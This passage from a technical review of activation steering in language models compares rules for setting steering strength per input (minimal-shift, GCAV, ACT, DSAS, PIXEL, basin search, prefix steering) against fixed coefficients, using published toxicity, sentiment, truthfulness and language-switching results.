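Gao and colleagues print one pair of outputs for each setting, and in four settings the steered text changes as intended. Steering away from truth turned a correct sentence about the Eiffel Tower into a false one about its height in dry weather. Steering towards truth replaced an invented Leonardo painting with Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. A mixed film review became wholly negative when steered in one direction and wholly positive when steered in the other.

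Steering failed in the hate-speech example. Without steering, the model wrote that social media can connect people but also spread misinformation. With the classifier's probability of hate at 0.9999 or above, it wrote that diverse perspectives foster "a richer and more inclusive society". Hateful posts often mention ethnic and religious groups, so the classifier may have learned to detect talk about social groups in general. The model's safety training may also have contributed. In the opposite setting, the model wrote a sentence about climate change. It contained no hate, but neither did the unsteered sentence, so the only visible effect was a change of subject.

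The sarcasm examples are hard to judge. Steering towards sarcasm produced a headline about a grocery ban on products featuring "Obama and Other Muslims", which could be satire or a plain report of something absurd. Steering towards sincerity changed a sentence about Trump's health care plan into a shorter one that reads no more sincerely. Eight examples are too few to establish a failure rate, but the hate-speech case shows that a classifier probability of 0.9999 doesn't ensure the behaviour.

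#### The blinded evaluation

For sentiment, Gao and colleagues also had a language model score the outputs without knowing which method had produced them. They generated three texts for each of 100 neutral prompts about films, giving 300 cases. The judge first removed invalid outputs, then scored the rest from 1 to 10. It could evaluate 265 cases, and the scores below come from the 160 in which the text was valid under every condition. GCS, the rival method, estimates a concept's direction from a distribution of classifier directions and used the same strength rule.

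| Text | Sentiment strength | Overall success | Quality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 2.88 | 6.05 | 7.91 | 7.93 |
| GCS | 2.14 | 5.76 | 7.88 | 7.89 |
| Unsteered | 1.74 | 5.61 | not scored | not scored |

RAPTOR raised sentiment strength by 1.14 points, but it stayed near the bottom of the scale even though the classifier's probability was almost at its maximum. RAPTOR's gain was nearly three times that of GCS, although both methods set their steering strengths to meet the target probability. The choice of steering direction therefore affected the output in a way that can't be detected by checking whether the classifier's target was met.

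The overall success score is weak evidence that steering worked, because text with no steering received 5.61. The quality scores leave out 140 of the 300 cases, and if steering made some of those texts invalid, the scores overstate the quality of a typical output. The experiment therefore supports a real but weak effect on sentiment in the cases where all the texts were valid.

### What later layers do with a shift

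A shift can reach its target at one layer and lose its effect before the model chooses a word. *Stories in Space* tracked this layer by layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model read short stories and, after each sentence, rated how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. The study trained a linear regression at each layer to predict these ratings from the activation. It then steered along the regression's weights for happiness and used the regressions at other layers to measure how far through the model the change persisted.

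Steering a single early layer raised the predicted happiness at that layer, but the increase faded within a few layers and the model's own ratings did not change. Steering layers 7 to 14 of 32 produced an increase that lasted through to the output.

They attribute the fading to self-repair, meaning that later layers correct the altered activation. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers at later layers measure along different directions. Layers add to the activation, so the steering vector stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that opposes it. With ‖w‖ = 0.5, a shift of −15.2 lowers the logit by 7.6 at the layer where the operator applies it. If a later classifier had the same ‖w‖ but its direction had a cosine of 0.2 with the first, its logit would fall by only 1.5 even if the whole shift were still there. Measuring how much of the difference between steered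 and unsteered activations still lies along the original vector would distinguish the two explanations.

Either way, the choice of direction mattered. The same researchers found that steering along the difference of means at a single layer changed the ratings. It affected unintended emotions less than steering along the regression weights did, but its largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that behaviour responds mainly to movement along the difference of means.

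#### Recomputing the strength at each layer

When shifts fade between layers, the minimal-shift rule has to keep steering after the first layer, which it wouldn't need to do if the shift carried over in full and neighbouring classifiers agreed. For example, if the unsteered logit is 3 at every layer, the target is −4.6 and ‖w‖ is 0.5, the first layer needs a shift of −15.2. If half of the change in the logit disappears between one layer and the next, the logit rises back to −0.8 at the second layer. The rule then adds a shift of −7.6 there and at every later layer. Over eight layers the shifts total 68.4 units in size, compared with 15.2 without fading.

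Recomputing the strength therefore keeps the classifier's probability at its target despite the fading, but the total distance grows. An operator who looked only at the size of each shift could miss that growth.

RAPTOR's runs suggest that a shift at one layer often fails to meet the targets at later layers. If shifts carried over perfectly and the classifiers agreed, each prompt would need only one shift, so about 4% to 6% of the layer-prompt pairs in these settings would be shifted. The actual share was 54% to 83%. If each logit included the effect of earlier shifts, as intended, then most layers received activations that did not yet meet their extreme targets. Some of the extra shifts may have been small corrections, since the rule also moves an activation that misses its target very slightly.

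The halving example doesn't fully explain the results in *Stories in Space*. At that rate, the effect of steering layers 7 to 14 would also have vanished long before layer 32. Since it lasted, the repeated shifts must have changed something more durable, perhaps what the layers in between added to the activation. The comparison also doesn't show how much the number of layers matters, because eight shifts can add more steering in total than one. Testing a single shift as large as the eight combined would control for this.

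The operator can detect fading with little compute, before generating any text, by leaving some later layers unsteered and checking their classifiers' probabilities. These probabilities measure whether the change has carried forward, because the rule doesn't fix them as it does at steered layers. They don't measure behaviour, though, and the later classifiers may have learned the same irrelevant correlation.

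### Behaviours and inputs that respond weakly or in reverse

Steering can also change behaviour in the wrong direction. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 behaviours, using 500 two-answer test questions for each, and measured the change in the gap between the two answers' logits. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviours. A vector with no consistent connection to the behaviour would be expected to do so on 50% of questions. These figures count any movement in the wrong direction, however small, so many of the reversals may not have changed the model's answer.

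If steering had the opposite of its intended effect on the output, the minimal-shift rule would not detect it. The rule would keep moving the activation until the classifier's probability reached the target, and an input that started further from the target would get a larger push in the wrong direction. Braun used a fixed vector, the difference of means, so it is unknown how often this happens under the minimal-shift rule.

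#### Measures that predict unreliable behaviours

Braun found that two measurements of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be unreliable to steer. The first is directional agreement, the cosine between the steering vector and each training question's activation difference (wanted answer minus unwanted answer). The second is d' along the steering vector. Behaviours with a higher average cosine or a higher d' had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

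Braun also found that the individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. This is nearly the same measurement as directional agreement. If Δᵢ is the difference for question i, θᵢ its angle to the steering vector s, and s the average of all the Δᵢ, then

‖s‖ = average of ‖Δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ.

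When the differences all have the same length, the ratio of that length to ‖s‖ is one divided by their average cosine with s. A ratio of 2 means an average cosine of 0.5, and a ratio of 4 means 0.25. Differences that point in many directions cancel when averaged, leaving a short vector that describes few of the individual questions well.

Classifier accuracy would have been a poor predictor of which behaviours steered badly. Even for those behaviours, the two classes separated almost completely along the weights of a logistic regression. But Braun measured this on the same 1,000 activations that trained the classifier, and with 4,096 coordinates a plane can almost always separate that many points, whatever their labels. The distance between the classes, measured by d' along the classifier's direction, was more informative than the lack of overlap because it was still lower for the behaviours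 that steered badly.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Two vectors for the same behaviour could be nearly perpendicular (a cosine of 0.07) or quite similar (0.86), but no kind of prompt was clearly best. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one kind was usually easy with the others.

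The same was not true of individual questions. How well a question responded to one vector often predicted poorly how it would respond to another, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. So a reversal isn't a fixed property of the question, and the measures above identify unreliable behaviours but not which inputs will reverse. All these results come from one layer of one model.

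#### Inputs on which the model is already certain

For individual inputs, the model's own certainty is a better guide. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. They first collected six answers to each question, one by always choosing the most likely token and five by random sampling. They called an error confident if the most-likely-token answer came up again in at least four of the five samples, and uncertain if it came up again in at most two and none of the six answers was correct. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of questions on which the model abstained.

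| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The random direction had the same side effects on neutral text, so the gains on uncertain errors depended on which direction was used. The same steering vector helped very little on confident errors, probably because a wrong answer that scores far above the alternatives remains the top answer after moderate steering.

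These figures come from the difference of means. On uncertain errors, the classifier direction did about as well in Qwen (28 points) and Gemma (18), but worse in Llama (32). So the output followed the classifier's direction much more closely for this concept than for truthfulness.

An operator may not need another classifier to predict which inputs will be hard to steer. Sadeghi and Becker found that a classifier on the activations separated uncertain from confident errors no better than a simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens of the answer.

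Steering rarely supplied the right answer. Among questions where the first answer was wrong but one of the samples was correct, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% in the three models, while the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. With 33 to 71 such questions per model, the differences could easily be chance.

### Trials with language and style

Huang and Wang (2025), in *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors*, used the minimal-shift rule and a layer filter to steer Llama 3 8B Instruct towards writing Python code and towards or away from French. Anyone can check for these concepts by looking at the reply. Huang and Wang report individual replies without success rates, so their trials don't show how often each outcome occurs.

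The training data for the Python classifiers consisted of ordinary requests and the same kind of request with an added instruction to use Python. When asked how to make American coffee, the steered model responded with Python code, although the prompt had not mentioned Python. The code was simple and somewhat repetitive, but the intended change was obvious.

Removing code was harder. When a prompt about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle explicitly asked for Python, a target of 0.9 had no effect. A target of 0.99 removed the code, but the reply broke off. With a milder prompt that mentioned only a PC, 0.9 removed the code and 0.99 brought it back. Cheng and Amo Alonso found that stricter targets changed the share of toxic texts consistently, but that result was averaged over many texts, and a stricter target can evidently have the opposite effect on a single reply.

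French showed a different asymmetry. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate at every layer except the first. Steering a French question towards English gave a reply entirely in English, but steering an English question towards French gave one that began in English and continued mostly in French. Huang and Wang also trained classifiers on English questions with and without a request to answer in French. Steering towards French with these classifiers gave a mixture of the two languages, with English translations in brackets. Steering the other way gave a reply fully in English, although it was introduced as a recipe "in French".

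The same classifiers worked in both directions, so their accuracy can't explain the difference. There was also no single French direction, since the two ways of building the training data gave quite different weights even though both could steer the language.

In a larger experiment, *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found a similar asymmetry with Chinese by steering Qwen3.5-2B at one layer at a time. The steering direction was the principal component (one of the main directions of variation in the activations) that best separated Chinese from English, rather than a classifier's weights. At layer 18 of 24, a strong shift towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random shift of the same length. A strong shift towards English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while a random shift left it at 87%.

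In Huang and Wang's trials, steering towards English worked smoothly across the middle layers, but steering towards Chinese was very difficult at layer 12. When Srivastav removed the language component at the last layer, without pushing towards either language, the share of Chinese characters fell from 89% to 18%. That model seems to fall back on English when the signal for another language weakens. If Llama 3 does the same, that would explain why English was the easier direction for Huang and Wang.

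The sizes of Srivastav's shifts also show how much the classifier's verdict can differ from the text. A strength of 1 moves an average activation from one language's mean to the other's, so a classifier with its boundary halfway between the means would change its verdict at 0.5. The settings that Srivastav lists as representative use 2 or 3, except for one at the last layer.

In Huang and Wang's experiments, steering failed most clearly with Arabic. The classifiers again had high test accuracy, but the steered replies contained scattered Arabic characters and were often incomplete or nonsensical. Changing the target probability did not help. Huang and Wang conclude that steering can switch between abilities a model already has but can't create new ones.

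Their follow-up test only partly supports this. They repeated the experiment on a version of Llama 3 that other developers had trained further on Arabic. When asked for a cookie recipe in Arabic, this model wrote one but then began to repeat itself. Steering it from Arabic to English worked, but steering it from English to Arabic produced an English opening followed by one Arabic word over and over. The model could write Arabic when prompted, so a lack of ability can't fully explain why steering failed.

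## Input-dependent strength compared with a fixed coefficient

The minimal-shift rule is worth its added complexity only if setting the strength separately for each input gives better text than one well-chosen coefficient. Most published comparisons favour input-dependent rules, but many of them also change the steering direction, the layers or the amount of tuning. When researchers changed only the strength, the benefit was often small. It was larger when many inputs needed no steering, because a fixed coefficient disturbs those inputs unnecessarily.

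### GCAV's experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared GCAV with Activation Addition (ActAdd), which computes a vector from pairs of contrasting prompts and adds it at a fixed scale. They ran Llama 2 7B Chat on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in their test data. They then used Llama 2 13B Chat to measure perplexity, once for the prompt and reply together and once for the reply alone.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity, prompt and reply | Perplexity, reply only |
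|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.181 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Prompt asking for harmless text | 0.191 | 60.0 | 91.2 |
| Editing output probabilities | 0.163 | 6.8 | 78.5 |
| ActAdd | 0.162 | 34.1 | 100.3 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 8.2 | 59.3 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 21.3 | 71.8 |

GCAV-Output halved the toxicity, while ActAdd reduced it by a tenth. The effect of GCAV-Output on fluency is less clear, since perplexity rose from 13.7 to 21.3 when the calculation included the prompt but fell slightly for the reply alone. ActAdd raised perplexity in both calculations. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) notes that several studies have found perplexity an unreliable measure of text quality. The scoring model here also comes from the same family as the steered one.

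On 1,000 random prompts, GCAV-Output lowered toxicity from 0.096 to 0.062, while ActAdd lowered it to 0.085, again by about a tenth. If ActAdd's only problem were a coefficient too small for very toxic prompts, it should have done relatively better on these milder ones. The problem may instead have been its direction or its layers.

The advantage shrank on the base model. On the most toxic prompts, toxicity was nearly the same with ActAdd (0.403) and GCAV-Output (0.396), and only GCAV-Input did clearly better than ActAdd. On random prompts, both versions of GCAV scored 0.100, compared with 0.106 for ActAdd and 0.112 without steering.

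The sentiment test used the openings of 1,000 negative film reviews, and a separate classifier judged whether the continuations were positive.

| Method | Chat model: success | Chat model: perplexity | Base model: success | Base model: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for positive text | 0.528 | 2.7 | 0.478 | 3.7 |
| Editing output probabilities | 0.484 | 10.4 | 0.496 | 45.4 |
| ActAdd | 0.424 | 24.9 | 0.455 | 3.7 |
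| GCAV-Input | 0.501 | 16.7 | 0.469 | 4.4 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.557 | 5.1 | 0.483 | 4.0 |

GCAV-Output beat ActAdd by 13 points on the chat model but by only 3 on the base model. Its lead over a plain prompt was 3 points on the chat model and half a point on the base model. With 1,000 reviews, chance could produce differences of that size. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* found that prompting beats steering at adding a concept but fails at removing one. GCAV's results partly fit this pattern, because the prompt came close to GCAV on positive sentiment but slightly increased toxicity.

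Zhang and colleagues also steered the chat model towards sport, formality and positive sentiment at once. They raised the strength for sport and held the other two constant. With GCAV, the text became more about sport, while formality and sentiment stayed stable or improved slightly. With ActAdd, the text became barely more about sport, but formality and sentiment changed a lot.

Two things other than adapting to the input could explain this. First, GCAV solves for all three strengths together, which corrects for the overlap between the vectors. An operator could make the same correction once, for an average activation, and then use fixed coefficients. Second, the sport vector used with ActAdd may have been a poor one, since increasing its strength barely changed the topic.

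The last piece of evidence is a plot in which steering strength correlates positively with prompt toxicity, as the rule's formula implies. The plot doesn't measure whether the extra steering on toxic prompts improved the replies.

### What a clean comparison holds constant

GCAV and ActAdd differ in the vector and the choice of layers as well as in the strength. GCAV's two versions use the same strength rule but differently trained classifiers. On the base model's most toxic prompts, they differ by 0.047, while GCAV-Output and ActAdd differ by 0.007. The classifier clearly matters a good deal, so we can't determine from Zhang and colleagues' results how much the input-dependent strength contributed.

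A clean comparison uses the same vector, layers, token positions, model and prompts for both methods. It also tunes the fixed coefficient on separate data, with as much effort as the researchers put into the adaptive rule's constants, because almost any rule looks good against an untuned coefficient. The two methods should be compared at equal side effects, usually by trying a range of settings for each and plotting the intended change against the side effects.

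A test of strength rules must apply every rule along the same direction. Herbster and colleagues do this with their fixed coefficient and both of their input-dependent rules. Xenos and colleagues compare four kinds of steering vector instead, so they keep the code for adding the vectors identical and try eleven strengths for each kind.

A stricter check would be to compute the adaptive strengths as usual and then shuffle them across inputs. If the text were just as good, the benefit would have come from the general level of the strengths and not from fitting them to each input.

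### Scaling by a classifier's probability

Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT) multiplies a fixed vector by a number that shrinks as the classifier becomes satisfied. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, designed it to make models answer truthfully. It steers the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, and selects the heads whose classifiers are most accurate. For a head output a, the rule is

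a′ = a + A(1 − p(a) + β)v,

where p(a) is the classifier's probability that the answer is truthful, and A and β are constants that the operator sets for all inputs. By default, v is the classifier's weight vector.

With A = 12 and β = 0, ACT adds 6v to a head output with a truthfulness probability of 0.5 and 0.6v to one at 0.95. The strength levels off at low probabilities, so a logit of −3 gives 11.4v and a logit of −6 gives 12.0v, although the minimal-shift rule would move the second output much further than the first. ACT also has no target, so it doesn't ensure that the moved activation reaches any particular probability.

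Besides varying steering strength by input, ACT groups the training questions into clusters and trains a separate classifier for each, which gives several steering directions. The researchers tested each idea alone on LLaMA 7B with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score combines truthfulness with informativeness.

| Setting | One direction | Several directions |
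|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 27.6 | 40.4 |
| Adaptive strength | 29.7 | 42.3 |

Without steering, the score was 23.1. Adaptive strength added about 2 points in both columns, while using several directions added almost 13. The researchers tuned the constants separately for each direction, so the fixed baseline was not weak. On the multiple-choice version with several directions, a tuned constant did about as well as adaptive strength (28.6% accuracy against 28.8%).

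Even the 2-point gain from adaptive strength is uncertain, because the automatic judge may overrate steered answers by more than that. It rated 58.0% of the full method's answers truthful, but human graders accepted only 47.9%. For the unsteered model, the two figures were close, at 24.0% and 23.4%. Adaptive strength added only about 2% to the running time on TruthfulQA.

### A gate for text that needs no steering

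*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) puts a similar factor in front of any steering method. If T(h) is the activation that the existing method would produce from h, DSAS uses

h′ = (1 − q(h))h + q(h)T(h),

where q(h) is a classifier's probability that the token comes from undesired text. When the existing method adds λv, this simplifies to h′ = h + λq(h)v. A toxic token gets almost the full vector and a harmless one almost nothing.

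The researchers trained the classifier on average activations from 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. To reduce overfitting, they first compressed the activations to their five main directions of variation. They compared three steering methods with and without the gate, trying a range of global strengths λ for each. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations when steering raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by at most 3%.

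| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA, without and with gate | 13.7, 8.6 | 4.5, 3.5 | 14.2, 9.8 |
| ITI, without and with gate | 16.5, 11.8 | 7.0, 3.2 | 18.8, 13.8 |
| LinEAS, without and with gate | 9.8, 4.0 | 6.5, 2.3 | 15.6, 12.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

ITI (Inference-Time Intervention) steers along a classifier's weights, and LinEAS learns a scale and a shift for each coordinate. The gate lowered toxicity in all nine pairs, often by a third or more. This is the best evidence that input-dependent strength helps, because both sides of each pair used the same steering function and the same global strengths were available to both.

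The researchers measured damage on Wikipedia sentences and exam questions, which are almost all harmless, so a fixed coefficient disturbs them while the gate mostly leaves them alone. With the gate, the operator can therefore use a larger λ on toxic text without adding much to the measured damage. Success in this experiment depends more on recognising text that needs no steering than on giving each toxic input exactly the right amount. CAST, which makes a yes-or-no decision and then applies a fixed strength, did better than ungated CAA in both Qwen models but much worse in Gemma. Because CAST uses different vectors, these results don't settle whether an on–off switch would be enough.

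Of the methods in this test, MERA is the closest to the minimal-shift rule. Toxicity was lower with MERA than with ungated ITI in all three models, but higher than with gated ITI. MERA did about as well as plain CAA, so steering along the difference of class means with a tuned coefficient can evidently work as well as steering along a classifier's weights with a computed strength.

The damage measures also leave out the quality of the steered replies. In a demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Ungated CAA turned the opening of a fairy tale into a remark about programming, while the gated version continued the story even at twice the global strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the gated version produced garbled text about files and numbers. The gate protects unrelated text but doesn't prevent strong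 steering from damaging replies on the steered topic.

Other methods learn the factor from data. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps a known concept direction and learns only how much of it to apply in each context. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) learns a coefficient for each token by imitating the activations that a written instruction would cause. It notes that some earlier methods with per-token coefficients bring every token to the same position along the steering vector, as the minimal-shift rule does for the tokens it moves. A written instruction shifts some tokens more than others, so a uniform end point may not be the best target.

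### Measuring the change in the next token

Dynamic Activation Composition needs no concept classifier at all. It sets the strength by how much steering would change the model's next-token probabilities. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, run the model twice at each step, once without steering and once at a strength of 2. They keep only the most likely tokens from the two runs, rescale their probabilities, and compute

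α = min(KL(p ‖ q), 2), with KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p holds the unsteered probabilities and q the steered ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ.

Suppose the operator steers towards Italian, and the model is choosing between one Italian word and one English word. If steering raises the Italian word's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.8 log 9 = 1.76, so the steering strength is nearly at its maximum. A few words later the text is already Italian, and steering would raise the next Italian word's probability only from 0.95 to 0.99. The divergence is then 0.04, so steering almost stops.

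Scalena and colleagues tested the rule on Mistral 7B Instruct and compared it with three schedules that ignore the input:

- the full strength at the first generated token only
- the same strength at every token
- a strength that falls steadily to zero over the reply

All four methods used the same kind of steering vectors, taken from worked examples with and without the desired property. First-token steering almost never switched the language. When asked for two types of desert, for example, the model correctly began with "Due", the Italian for "two", but then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering worked at a strength of 1 but produced nonsense at 4. The falling schedule kept the text more fluent at the same initial strength.

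When the researchers steered two properties at once, such as Italian and informality, the dynamic rule usually gave the best balance of control and perplexity. They had picked the best coefficient for each rival schedule, so poor tuning of the rivals doesn't explain the result. Those coefficients differed between properties, while the dynamic rule kept one setting throughout, which saves an operator work even where the text is no better. The operator still has to choose that setting, because the share of likely tokens included in the calculation affects the strength. All the results come from one model.

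The computed strengths were high for the first few tokens and then dropped sharply. Once the reply has begun in Italian, the model continues in Italian because of the words already generated. A classifier on the activations might also detect that the reply is already in Italian, but the minimal-shift rule would stop steering only if the classifier's target probability were low enough for ordinary Italian text to reach.

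The rule has two drawbacks. The second run makes generation take much more computation, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* notes. And the divergence measures only the size of the change. A vector that pushes the model towards nonsense also changes the probabilities a lot, so the rule would give it a high strength.

### A target angle

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PIXEL*, compute a minimal shift from geometry alone. Their target is the angle between the activation and the steering direction, which they express as a cosine s. Let a be the activation's coordinate along that direction and B the length of everything perpendicular to it. After a shift of α, the condition is

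(a + α)/√((a + α)² + B²) ≥ s,

and the smallest shift that satisfies it is

α = max(0, Bs/√(1 − s²) − a).

PIXEL's rule has the same structure as the minimal-shift rule, including zero strength for activations that already qualify, but its end point grows with B. An activation twice as long needs a shift twice as long, so the rule adjusts for length without a trained classifier. PIXEL derives the steering direction from the main directions in which activations differ between prompts with and without an instruction, such as one to avoid repeating myths. It also corrects the direction for each input, and chooses the layers and a position near the end of the prompt by trial.

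To test the strength rule, the researchers replaced it with a coefficient of 1 everywhere. On TruthfulQA, the computed strengths raised multiple-choice accuracy from 35.2% to 46.3% in Llama 3 8B, from 29.5% to 37.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 30.1% to 33.8% in Mistral 7B. On requests a model should refuse, Qwen2's score rose from 0.42 to 0.66.

These gains are much larger than ACT's, but the fixed coefficient of 1 was not tuned and may have been far too weak. The global steering vector is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, so a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by √2, or about 1.4 units. PIXEL's experiments used cosine targets of 0.85 and 0.9. For an activation with a = 0 and B = 10, reaching a target of 0.85 requires a shift of 16.1 units. The comparison may therefore be mostly between strong and weak steering. The fixed version also applied its coefficient at all positions and layers,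 so the two versions may also have steered in different places.

PIXEL's sensitivity test suggests that the overall level of steering strength matters more than its precise value. In Llama 3 8B, results stayed stable for targets from 0.6 upwards, although going from 0.6 to 0.9 nearly triples the coordinate the activation must reach. If such a wide range of strengths works, one fixed coefficient of the right size might work as well. In Mistral, though, results fell more noticeably at low targets.

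PIXEL usually did better than complete rival methods, but not always. In Mistral, for example, CAA scored 52.5 and PIXEL 50.7 on a TruthfulQA measure of the probability given to true answers. ACT, which adapts its strength, lowered accuracy on a test of social bias in all three models, including from 0.68 to 0.55 in Mistral. Adapting the strength evidently doesn't prevent the harm done by a poor direction or poorly chosen constants.

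### Landing in a stable region

The most careful comparison with a tuned coefficient is for a method that searches for stable regions of activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's layers pull activations towards such regions, which they call basins. In their view, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, and fails when it moves the activation too little or too far.

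To find the basins, they rotate an activation x towards a direction u at right angles to it, without changing its length:

x(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is x divided by its length. They pass the points on this path through several layers and measure how fast the output moves as θ changes. If it moves slowly, the layers are squeezing nearby activations together, which marks a basin. A fast stretch between two slow ones marks the barrier between basins.

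For each activation, the method searches along the steering direction for the slowest point in another basin and sets the strength so that the steered activation reaches that point. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, the method leaves the activation unchanged, because the text is then often already in the target language. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, it finds no second basin and uses a tuned fixed strength.

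Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. The vector was the difference between the average Chinese and English activations, and only its strength changed. They tuned the fixed strength on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia and tested on 10,000 other tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from general web text. The table shows the percentage of most likely next tokens that were Chinese and the percentage that were clearly not Chinese. The rest, such as punctuation, could belong to any language.

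| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Web text: Chinese | Web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned fixed | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Tuned fixed | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Basin search | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best for each input | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Basin search beat the tuned coefficient on both Wikipedia and web text, and the differences are statistically significant. But tuning the fixed coefficient accounted for about 90% of the total reduction in non-Chinese tokens on Wikipedia, and 87% on web text. If basin search had been compared only with the untuned coefficient, the whole reduction would have appeared to come from adaptive strength. Basin search's advantage was larger on web text, which the researchers had not used for tuning, so adapting the strength may matter most when the inputs differ from the tuning data.

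The last row comes from trying several strengths on each input and keeping the one that best avoided non-Chinese tokens. No practical rule can do this, because the choice requires knowing the result first. The row therefore gives an upper limit on the gain from adapting the strength with the vector unchanged. Basin search covered only 9% of the distance from the tuned coefficient to this limit on Wikipedia, and 37% on web text. The best strength does vary between inputs, but basin search predicts it only roughly.

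The experiment scores a single next token, so it doesn't measure whether a longer reply stays coherent. The search also has to run many points through several layers for each activation, which is a lot of computation for a gain of one to three percentage points. For an operator who prefers a fixed value, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests finding the largest strength at which the text doesn't clearly degenerate and tuning below it. It leaves prompt-dependent rules to future work.

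### Steering only the first tokens

An operator can also limit the damage by steering fewer tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) studies prefix steering, which applies a fixed strength c to one or a few consecutive tokens (k in total), starting with the last token of the prompt, and then stops.

Brief steering can have a lasting effect because later tokens attend to the altered position and to the words that followed from it. In one example, steering only the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it completed the refusal without further steering. Similarly, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to explain why the sky is blue after Finlayson and colleagues moved one token of its reply into the basin for refusals.

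A short push usually has to be stronger. Zhu and Zhu derive how much stronger for a single attention head. If an operator adds λr at several positions, adding βr at one position j has roughly the same effect when

β = λ × (total attention to all the steered positions)/(attention to position j).

If 128 positions receive equal attention and λ = 0.1, β is 12.8. The match is exact if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged, but steering normally changes them. In a test with 128 steered positions, the predicted value still gave the smallest average error of the strengths tried. A close match could also reproduce the side effects of steering everywhere, so it isn't necessarily desirable.

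The main experiments cover four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, and writing the final answer to a mathematics problem in each of two formats. For each task, the steering direction was the difference of class means. The researchers measured the damage from steering as lost accuracy on exam questions or on the mathematics problems. Steering one or five tokens often kept most of the control of full steering and preserved more accuracy, though full steering gave stronger control in some cases. Steering so few tokens even affected the format of the final answer, which comes after a long stretch of reasoning.

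This seems to conflict with Scalena and colleagues' finding that steering the first generated token fails to change the language. But the tasks differ, and Zhu and Zhu did not test language. A reply that begins with "Sorry" has already begun a refusal, whereas one that begins with "Due" can continue in either language. Zhu and Zhu also chose a strength for each steering duration, so they could compensate for a short prefix. An operator should therefore check that the first few tokens determine the behaviour in question before steering only those tokens.

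On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also compared prefixes with constant full steering, two schedules that fade out, Dynamic Activation Composition and ACT's strength rule. They gave ACT's rule a difference-of-means vector, which removes the advantage ACT gets from using several directions. Several alternatives gave more control than a short prefix on some tasks, but none was consistently better on both control and accuracy. A tuned fixed strength that stops after one to five tokens was therefore competitive with rules that recompute the strength at every step.

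The comparison wasn't quite fair to the adaptive rules. Zhu and Zhu tuned the fixed strength on 50 examples but copied the constants for ACT and Dynamic Activation Composition from the original papers. ACT's multiplier of 12 was chosen for attention heads in LLaMA 7B, and there is no reason to expect it to suit whole activations in another model. Full steering may also have been at a disadvantage. The candidate fixed strengths were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length, so the best value for steering every token could easily fall between two of them.

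Zhu and Zhu did not test the minimal-shift rule. An operator could apply it only at the last prompt token, and it would still skip prompts that already meet the target. It is unclear whether one minimal shift would be strong enough, since a brief intervention usually needs more strength than one repeated at every token.

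## How strong steering damages the text

The minimal-shift rule is based on the assumption that a shorter shift does less harm to the text, which is usually true along one fixed direction. But the rule also uses length to choose the direction, and it minimises each layer's shift separately. Length can be a poor predictor of damage in both cases.

### Length and damage

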